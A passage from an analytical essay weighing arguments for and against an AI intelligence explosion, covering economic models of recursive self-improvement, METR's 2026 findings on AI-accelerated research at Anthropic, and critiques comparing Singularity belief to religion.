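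The well-known parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Ben Garfinkel and others, replies to the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity. It argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since size isn't a single quantity either. The blogger Scott Alexander retold the joke in an open letter to Pinker, in which "larger than a human" supposedly has no meaning because a snake may be many feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble can have a large surface with almost nothing in it. His point was that such words can be ambiguous in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones, as when we say a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

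This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can't compare minds at all, but it leaves open whether AI will end up like the cruise ship or stay like the snake. Alexander accepts that present systems are better than people at many things and worse at others, but he expects even their weakest abilities to surpass ours with further progress. His prediction requires the weak abilities to keep improving along with the strong ones.

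He has some evidence that they do. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared many language models' scores on a range of benchmarks, or standard tests. According to Alexander, they found that one factor explains about 80% of the variance in a model's scores "on any benchmark". The figure is about right, but "any" is too strong, because the 80% describes the benchmarks taken together. The factor is the single number per model that best accounts for all its scores, and it could explain much less of the variation on a particular benchmark.

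The finding may arise because newer language models generally have more data and computing power behind them, and so improve at many things together. Age would similarly explain most of the variation in height, vocabulary and running speed among children aged five to fifteen. The finding is good evidence that the usual way of improving AI improves many abilities at once. But it is little evidence about abilities that no benchmark covers, such as choosing a research question worth months of work, and none about whether the pattern continues above the human level.

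The feedback loop doesn't require intelligence to be one general quantity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help with other valuable work. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. In their model, AI could quickly get better at improving AI while its effect on the rest of the economy grew slowly. They think a realistic version of this scenario would be very uneven and would include other tasks where answers are easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics.

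Even if intelligence is many separate skills, an explosion could still happen in the skills that matter for building AI. But Good's conclusion that machines would surpass us at everything would then need a further argument that skill at AI research can produce the other skills.

### Whether improvements get harder to find

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, starts with the amount of growth that the hypothesis requires. Self-improving systems would have to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and quickly, which would take a long run of improvements with sustained returns. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He also doubts that the returns would last, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first.

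He then gave reasons to expect returns to fall. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. A process with many parts tends to be held back by the part that improves most slowly. Physics limits how far chips can shrink and how much energy they can use. Large increases in computing power have tended to produce much smaller increases in performance. Finally, he argued that neither Chalmers's nor Bostrom's defence of the hypothesis supports the growth claim well enough to overcome these reasons. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the AI researcher François Chollet had made related objections earlier.

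Thorstad disputes the unstated premise in Good's paragraph that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. His argument is a good reason to reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a weaker reason to think that one won't happen, because most of the history it draws on comes from fields where people did all the research.

Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the doublings continued because companies kept hiring. People take decades to raise and train, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI researcher on any suitable computer. If AI can do the research, a company could get 18 times as many researchers by buying more hardware.

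Cunningham and colleagues turned this dispute into a condition that someone could check. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms affect the search for still better ones in two ways. They can make the remaining ideas easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the search. The total effect is

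k = a + (b × c)

Here a is the direct effect of a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency on the pace of improvement. The indirect effect combines c, the percentage gain in AI capability from that 1%, and b, the percentage gain in the pace of improvement from each 1% of extra capability. The exponent in the growth equation given earlier is k, so progress accelerates without more people or hardware only if k is above 1.

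If people do all the research, only a matters, and economists have found it to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms have found the same. But suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4 and c is 0.8. If b is 0.5, the total, a + bc, is 0.8 and progress slows down. If b rises to 0.8, the total is 1.04 and progress accelerates, even though ideas are just as hard to find as before. So even if critics are right about diminishing returns, an explosion could still happen if AI helps enough with research.

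How much AI helps with AI research depends partly on which improvements it can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging fruit. Such a robot can pick many apples on its first day and very few on its second. Whether the self-improvement loop continues depends on whether the next agent can find improvements that the current one can't.

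METR tried something close to this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that a further 1% took about 16 hours of skilled human work, worth around $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 to spend on improving a version from March 2026 that people had already optimised heavily, and they made only small contributions. This is some evidence for the apple-picking view, though the test began after most of the easy gains had been found, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

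### Whether hardware and experiments set the pace

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power, data and time. If research needs experiments as well as ideas, producing many more ideas mostly means that more of them wait to be tested. This objection concerns the time each generation takes as well as the size of the improvement. According to it, machines may think much faster than people without making research much faster.

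Experiments do use a great deal of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experimental training runs rather than final ones. They also list human labour, training data, and the computing power needed to train models and run AI researchers as possible bottlenecks. In their model, a shortage of any input that has no good substitute weakens the feedback.

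Suppose, for example, that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process infinitely efficient, training still needs half as much computing power as before. Progress might look explosive for a while and then stop, which the paper calls a "growth spurt". Something similar happens when a process is already near its limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as efficient.

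Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, applied the objection to science more generally. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses, most of which lead nowhere. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random, so β stands for its intelligence. Each test takes the same time whatever the agent's intelligence. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking one of them is

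β + (1 − β)r

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 has a 19% chance of making a discovery, and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9 has a 91% chance. The superintelligent agent therefore makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its advantage rises towards a limit of 9, the ratio of the two values of β.

Luuk ran the simulation in six settings and at five levels of intelligence, with 100 runs for each combination. Each test took 100 times as long in the physical setting as in the digital one. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis took 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. In the digital setting, compulsory waits for authorisation cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

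The advantage has a ceiling because of how Luuk defined intelligence. His agents can only choose among hypotheses. A clever one can't invent a faster test, learn more from a result, run many experiments at once or replace an experiment with a calculation, all of which human scientists do. The simulation is good evidence that slow tests keep progress slow, but it can't show how far a superintelligence could shorten them.

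Luuk also acknowledges that these bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital domains, and much of AI research is digital. His argument is therefore stronger against the idea that a new superintelligence would master nanotechnology within days than against an intelligence explosion in software. The bottlenecks still apply to new chips and power stations, which have to be physically built.

Proponents have two main replies. One is that AI can pay for more hardware. Better AI earns its developer more money to buy chips, which are then used to produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think individual AI companies already benefit from this, though they expect such economic loops to be slower than the loop in which AI improves algorithms. The other reply comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion. He argues that researchers can check results in AI research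 much as they can in mathematics, where AI went from failing at sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. He also estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do roughly 50 times as much work each week.

Fifty times the work doesn't mean fifty times the progress, and specialists disagree widely about how much progress it would produce. While discussing its Mythos model, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress through more productive staff would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, interprets this as a gain of about 40 times, and suggests that if this meant people working 40 times as fast, progress would be much more than twice as fast. Economists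 have not resolved the matter, and two who tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing power got inconclusive results.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. According to Noahpinion's summary, OpenAI's own data suggested that AI could automate only short pieces of research, and further progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

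That last point depends on the period and the measure. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves, including straight lines and accelerating ones, to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Acceleration from a new kind of model doesn't necessarily mean that AI was doing the research.

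The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has sped up. But according to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the last, and their model suggested that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. This direct evidence of diminishing returns is more relevant than evidence from chips or farming because it comes from AI itself. But it comes largely from years when people did most of the work, so it can't show how much cheaper research becomes once AI does more of it.

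Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify the whole loop. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents came into use, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. At that rate, a ten-point rise makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at the 15% threshold.

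They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger. Both numbers are uncertain, and in a research note for METR (2026), two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They found none of the arguments for a bottleneck overwhelming and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper cites estimates ranging from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. If the threshold is based on the lower estimate, switching to the higher one, with everything else the same, would reduce it to about 8%, and the 9% gain would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. If it is based on the higher estimate, switching to the lower one would raise it to about 29%.

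Even the idea of algorithmic progress may be misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Most of the gains may come from better data, and many may come from a few methods that work best in very large training runs. In that case, AI that is good at inventing algorithms would speed up progress less than the historical record suggests, because part of past improvement came from more data and bigger computers.

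### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 the scores of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using the interviews and internal data as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

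METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the speed-up. Noahpinion quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of that increase, which does not mean that AI did 80% of the research. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

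The argument for the 80% figure relies partly on timing. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, explains that the acceleration seems to have begun in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Extra staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubted that any of these could explain why it had lasted. This reasoning is reasonable, but it provides much weaker evidence than an experiment would, because nobody has seen how fast Anthropic would have progressed without Claude.

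Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

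Ord raised a serious objection to the scores, the part of METR's evidence that outsiders can see. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he calculated that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the only part of the analysis that wasn't redacted. 80,000 Hours, which reports the exchange, adds that METR repeated its calculation with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly always got a figure of about 2. Ord's point still matters because anyone who doesn't want to take METR's word for the redacted evidence has to rely on the scores.

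According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers. METR also said that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look fast by comparison.

Some people changed their minds. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt later said he had been seriously wrong. His change of mind counts for more than the approval of people who had always expected a large speed-up, though he too was reacting to a document with most of its evidence missing.

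### Why the estimates differ

Measurements of this one company vary enormously, depending on what people count:

| What people measured at Anthropic | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Own productivity, as judged by staff using the best internal model | about 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times |
| Growth in benchmark scores, including the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times |
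| Growth in benchmark scores, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Growth in benchmark scores, allowing for a one-off jump from a larger training run | 1.4 times |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the 12 comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In an earlier survey of AI use, METR (2026) had explained why people's estimates of their speed probably exaggerate the value of their work. When AI makes a task quick, people do more of it, including work that was not worth doing before. An engineer who makes twenty charts in the time one used to take is twenty times faster at making charts, but may need only two of them.

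Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's own eightfold figure as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality.

Experiments would be better, but they have become hard to run. METR used to assign programmers at random to work with or without AI, and found that early 2025 models slowed experienced ones down. Newer models seem to speed them up. But in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR judged the method unreliable because some programmers refused to take part or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. The results probably understated the gain from AI as a result.

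Company-wide progress differs from both speed and output. Suppose the rate of progress rises as a fixed power of staff productivity, and a 40-fold productivity gain would double it, as in Redwood's reading of Anthropic's estimate. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by about 30%, and a twelvefold gain by about 60%. Even the larger figure is less than METR's doubling, so either Anthropic's conversion was too pessimistic or something besides staff productivity contributed. But the calculation shows how someone can honestly report a twelvefold gain in their own productivity while the company's models improve less than twice as fast.

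The public and the companies can also see different evidence. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index, whereas Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. The reason for the difference was unclear. Naam's sceptical article came out before METR published the scores of the unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend.

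Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. The company had set a threshold for stronger safety measures at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", and METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The two figures are consistent, but the uncertainty in the measurement is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. METR still concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market launch that it has crossed the threshold, 80,000 Hours reports. The filing cites both the current pace and what the company expects from its next models.

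This is consistent with the finding of Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. METR measured how much faster progress has become, while the economists asked whether AI could keep accelerating progress if people, hardware and every other outside input stopped growing. At Anthropic, those inputs were still growing. METR ruled out a change in how fast training computing power was growing, but computing power kept growing and contributed to progress throughout.

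After a doubling today, the pace of progress could level off or keep doubling. It would level off if further increases kept shrinking, like the gains in the series of machines that never reaches 120. If it kept doubling, two years of progress would take six months, then three months, then six weeks, which is the future 80,000 Hours warns about.

To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how close the company is to running short of ideas, data or computing power. METR looked for such limits and found no significant ones that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits from the public report.

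## The charge that belief in the Singularity is a religion

Many critics reject the Singularity by comparing it to the Rapture, when many American evangelicals expect Christ to take the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. These critics do not discuss returns on research or shortages of computing power.

Critics who call belief in the Singularity a religion may mean that the prediction resembles religious prophecy, that people believe it for religious reasons, or that either of these makes it false. Each claim needs its own evidence. The resemblance doesn't show why people believe the prediction, and neither the resemblance nor their reasons for believing it show that it is false.

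### From a science-fiction joke to a slogan

The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod used the joke in *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which a character speaks of "the Rapture for nerds", as the SF Encyclopedia notes. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who reviewed the book, used the phrase as a plain synonym for the Singularity in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. The Los Angeles Review of Books credits MacLeod with using it first, but MacLeod denies coining it. The novelist Charles Stross said in an online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), that MacLeod had picked it up somewhere else, though Stross couldn't remember where. The novel is therefore the earliest documented use, but probably not the origin.

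The joke was not always hostile. In the novel, the nerds turn out to be right, because they get their Rapture and are still conscious afterwards. A year later, Williams (1999) reported in *On our way to the technorapture*, a magazine review of three books about the future, that the Extropians, the futurist movement whose definition Yudkowsky later criticised, jokingly called the future they expected "the technorapture". Stross used the phrase to criticise careless fiction. In an article that Canavan (2008) quoted on his blog, he complained that novelists had turned Vinge's idea into "magic pixie dust that could do anything".

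In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, mocked the forecasters in a special issue about the Singularity. First Things' *Singularity Watch* quotes it calling the Singularity "the Rapture for geeks". The journalist quoted in the post accused Kurzweil and those who share his view of wild extrapolation, a poor grasp of neuroscience and a habit of predicting wonders within "a period so conveniently short" that they could hope to live for ever. The complaint about extrapolation is an argument about the forecasts themselves, though the quoted passage gives no example, while the remark about timing concerns why people believe them. First Things, a religious magazine, recommended the coverage with evident pleasure.

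The law professor Richard Dooling published *Rapture for the Geeks* the same year, and Stross and Cory Doctorow titled their 2012 comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) defined the phrase simply as a derisive term for the Singularity.

### Horgan's "cult" and a reply

In 2010 the science journalist John Horgan responded to a *New York Times* article about Kurzweil with *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American. He called the Singularity movement a cult and described the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, as "a revival meeting for the faithful".

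Horgan made one good argument using religion. He thought the newspaper had implied that people should take the Singularity seriously because accomplished people believe in it. He answered that he also knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites famous believers as evidence, but it gives no reason to disbelieve in the Singularity.

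Horgan's argument against the forecast itself concerned the brain. Kurzweil had written that reverse-engineering the brain was manageable because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding more complexity. He added that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained little from it, and treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease kept failing.

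Horgan was right to doubt the genome argument. A short set of instructions for growing a brain can still be very hard to understand, because the instructions work only through the chemistry of a developing body. The medical failures also count against Kurzweil's hopes of living for centuries. But they are weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, since engineers built today's AI systems by training artificial networks on data, without first working out how the brain does it. Whether Kurzweil's admirers are a cult has no bearing on any of these arguments.

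A year later, Singularity Utopia (2011), a pseudonymous enthusiast, lost patience with the comparison after reading an article about the novelist William Gibson and "geek rapture". *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* argued that critics were treating two things as the same because they shared a feature. A cheetah and a car are both fast, but a car is not a cheetah. Technology might likewise produce something as pleasant as heaven without any god, and Singularity Utopia thought that confidence in human skill was closer to atheism than to faith.

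The cheetah example works against the claim that the Singularity must be a religion because it promises paradise, but not against the worry that people who want paradise, including atheists, are bad at judging evidence for it. The author also treated the critics much as they had treated believers, attributing their view to "intellectual poverty" and suggesting that science-fiction writers felt threatened because reality was outdoing their stories.

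### What scholars of religion have argued

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has made the most detailed case for the resemblance. He compared the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose outlook he called "Apocalyptic AI", with ancient Jewish and Christian texts, including the Book of Revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise the outlook's four features. Believers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to end this alienation, and they expect people to enter it by uploading their minds into machines. Geraci also sees a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces the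 old world, much as technology in Apocalyptic AI makes a paradise on earth before machines displace biological life.

The comparison with religion closely fits Moravec and Kurzweil, and writers still use it. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, starts from both men and their dream that technology will mend a broken world, extend the life of the body and free the mind from it. Writers sympathetic to the Singularity have also noticed the likeness. Broderick (2012) wondered whether accelerating technology might bring some "secular mix" of the Apocalypse and the Parousia, the second coming of Christ.

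The charge fits Good's argument much less well. Geraci and Robinson list his intelligence explosion among the early claims behind the movement, but none of the argument's five premises involves uploading, immortality or a separation of mind from body. A person could accept all five and still expect to die of old age. The religious features are mostly found in what Kurzweil and Moravec expect to happen after the intelligence explosion.

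The fearful version of the belief resembles apocalyptic religion in a different way. Apocalyptic texts promise the faithful a new world, while someone who expects extinction foresees no heaven for anybody. But many fearful proponents also think that a superintelligence with the right goals could create a permanent utopia, so they too see a choice between paradise and destruction.

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, an earlier article by Geraci, goes beyond resemblance and makes a causal claim. Its abstract states that belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds is "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". Similarity between texts is weak evidence for this claim. Two traditions can resemble each other because one shaped the other, or because people everywhere want to avoid death.

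Other writers have proposed other causes. Beth Singler, whose essay Geraci and Robinson introduce, traces both the hope and the despair about AI to anxiety. Williams thought the Singularity appealed to a religious impulse built into human brains. The Observer (1995) found the roots of Extropianism in the self-help therapies of the 1970s, the individualism and work-out culture of the 1980s, and libertarian economics. All of these may have contributed. Showing that Christianity was the main cause would require comparing similar people who had and had not grown up around it, to see whether the first group believed in the Singularity more often. Even then, the result would explain why the idea is popular in the West without showing whether machines can design better machines.

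### The 2026 version

In April 2026 Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, made a secular version of the comparison in Palladium. His article *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* compares fears of AI with earlier predictions that technology would soon destroy civilisation. He thinks Christian millenarian movements only "rhyme" with modern fears of technology, because those movements expected Christ to bring a utopia.

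He found no popular fear of this kind during the early Industrial Revolution or the decades after 1860, when trains and electric light were changing daily life. It appeared right after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. After 1945 people feared nuclear explosions, then worldwide fallout, then nuclear winter. Others expected overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or global warming to end civilisation. This timing counts against explaining fear of AI mainly by Christianity, which was hardly weaker in 1860 than in 1920.

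According to Landau-Taylor, a successful apocalyptic prediction spreads in stages. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then describe a vivid scenario in which it happens within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they carefully label as assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenario without mentioning that it rests on assumptions. The public waits twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

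He argues that the error lies in moving from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", and he gives examples from AI. In a long 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed a path that was simpler to analyse but, she admitted, "relatively unrealistic". *AI 2027*, a popular scenario published in 2025, later added a note that 2027 had been its forecasters' single most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. He thinks that without the models, all that remains is that experts "just kind of feel a vibe that it's happening soon".

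Landau-Taylor is right to ask for evidence about timing and to point out that a precise calculation can rest on a guess. He is less fair in describing the evidence that exists. METR was already publishing its time horizons when he wrote, and its investigation at Anthropic followed in November. People can dispute those measurements, as Ord did, but they are evidence rather than a vibe. Landau-Taylor offers no comparable evidence for his judgement that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation.

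His list of failures also mixes predictions that failed with others that may not have. Baldwin's is the clearest failure, because the war came, bombers burned whole cities, and European civilisation survived. The mass starvation that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s didn't end civilisation either. But nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so forecasts of the effects of one remain untested, though Landau-Taylor gives reasons to doubt the models behind nuclear winter. He says himself that governments required filters and cleaner processes in the 1970s, so the warnings about pollution may have been correct and look false only because people acted on them.

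Landau-Taylor takes a more careful position than Horgan. He writes that people should judge each prediction separately, on its own reasoning, and asks them to insist on a complete argument. He does not claim that the pattern refutes the fear of AI.

### How much a likeness to failed prophecies can prove

A genetic argument judges a belief by its origin. Such arguments have a legitimate use. Suppose you believe it is a quarter past three because of a clock on the wall, and then learn that the clock stopped last week. You have lost your reason for the belief, but it may still be true. Likewise, if people believe in the Singularity only because they fear death, their belief is no evidence for it, and the forecast has to be judged on whatever other evidence there is.

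This charge matters most to people who rely on the judgement of experts. Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, gave a talk in 2016 that likened fantasies of superintelligence to religious obsession. In the synopsis that Boucher reposted, he called apocalyptic ideas a hazard that "preferentially infects smart people". If he is right, the number of clever people who believe in the Singularity should not persuade anyone else to believe in it. Landau-Taylor's history supports a similar conclusion, since well-informed people sincerely expected several catastrophes that did not happen. But readers who have checked an argument themselves have much less reason to doubt it when they learn that its author had a bad reason for making it.

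Resemblance can also be evidence in its own right, if false forecasts sound like prophecy more often than true ones do. Suppose someone gives a forecast a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, before noticing what it sounds like, and suppose that 90% of false forecasts of great change sound like prophecy. The effect of noticing the resemblance then depends on how many true ones do:

| True forecasts that sound like prophecy | Probability after noticing the resemblance |
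|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 10% | 3% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. If true forecasts sound like prophecy as often as false ones do, the resemblance is not evidence either way. The drop is large only if true forecasts of great change rarely sound like prophecy.

There is some reason to think that accurate accounts of drastic change often sound religious. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi argued, half seriously, that the Singularity has already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution. It brought unpredictable technological growth, a disorienting change in human life, and the end of ancient limits on space and time. Someone who had accurately described the world of 1918 in 1770 would have sounded like a prophet. Climate change is a more recent example. In *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*,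 Mascareño (2024) argues that the same apocalyptic script, in which catastrophe is inevitable and yet avoidable if people act now, shapes how societies respond to both climate change and AI. But the evidence that carbon dioxide warms the planet comes from physics, and activists' use of this script doesn't weaken it.

Features that a true forecast would not need are better warning signs. A participant in the 2012 discussion with Doctorow and colleagues recalled the editor Kevin Kelly's observation that people who predict utopia always expect it before they die. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, and he has made considerable efforts to live that long. Good once guessed that his machine would arrive in 1978, when he would have been 61. This pattern is a reason to distrust the dates that hopeful forecasters give. It is a weaker reason to distrust people who expect the machines to kill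 them. Selection may also explain part of the pattern, because someone who expects superintelligence in 300 years has little reason to write a book about it.

The track record can supply a starting probability. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of a first success after n failures as 1/(n + 2), assuming that every success rate was equally likely to begin with. Landau-Taylor describes eight fears that came before AI: modern war, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and warming. If all eight count as failures, the next has a 10% chance of coming true under this rule, which is still a high risk for the end of civilisation. Leaving out the three nuclear cases as untested and warming as unfinished raises the chance to about 17%. Adding 200 failed religious prophecies lowers it to about half a percent.

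So the answer depends heavily on which predictions someone counts, and the record provides no basis for deciding where to stop. The rule is also crude because the eight fears are not independent, and a critic could reasonably start with a much lower success rate. The list could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

The list also concerns doom, whereas an intelligence explosion could turn out well. Earlier predictions about thinking machines are more relevant to the explosion itself. Good's date of 1978 passed without his machine, and so did the end of the twentieth century. In 2008, Pinker made a broader comparison, likening the Singularity to jet-pack commuting and other childhood visions that never arrived. Such failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates. They are weaker evidence about whether machines that improve AI would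 set off an explosion, since no machine of the kind Good described existed in 1978 to test the idea.

A low starting probability mainly raises the amount of evidence a proponent needs. If the forecast starts at 10%, evidence that is nine times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false raises its probability to 50%. If it starts at 0.5%, the evidence must be about 200 times as likely. Measurements of how fast AI improves AI could in principle provide evidence that strong, and further comparisons with the Book of Revelation could not weaken it.

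## Attacks on motives, competence and character

People who call the Singularity a religion are commenting on the believers as much as the belief. Other attacks are more personal. Critics accuse proponents of lying for money, of knowing nothing about brains and of inheriting their ideas from eugenicists, while proponents call sceptics mediocre or afraid. Many of these attacks are ad hominem arguments, which reject a claim because of the character, motives or circumstances of the person making it.

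Greedy and ignorant people often say true things, so attacking a person's motives, competence or character doesn't show that their claim is false. Sometimes the attack does give you a reason to put little weight on the person's word, which matters more the more you were relying on it.

A person's motives, competence and character matter when you have to take their word for something. If a mechanic says your car needs new brakes and you can't inspect them yourself, it matters whether he knows his trade, whether he was right about the last ten cars and whether he earns a commission on brakes. None of this matters once he shows you a pad worn down to the metal. In the debate about AI, a researcher's honesty matters when she reports what colleagues say in private, a forecaster's record matters when he asks people to trust his dates, and a company's profits matter when it asks the public to treat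 its warnings as disinterested.

Discrediting a witness also proves less than critics tend to assume. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and an engineer warns you about it. You believe she would do so 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so her warning should raise your estimate to 47%. If you then learn that her employer profits from such warnings, you might decide that she would warn you 60% of the time even if there were no danger, which lowers your estimate to 13%. Learning her motive removes nearly all the value of her testimony, but it is no reason to go below the 10% you started with.

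### Myers and Kurzweil

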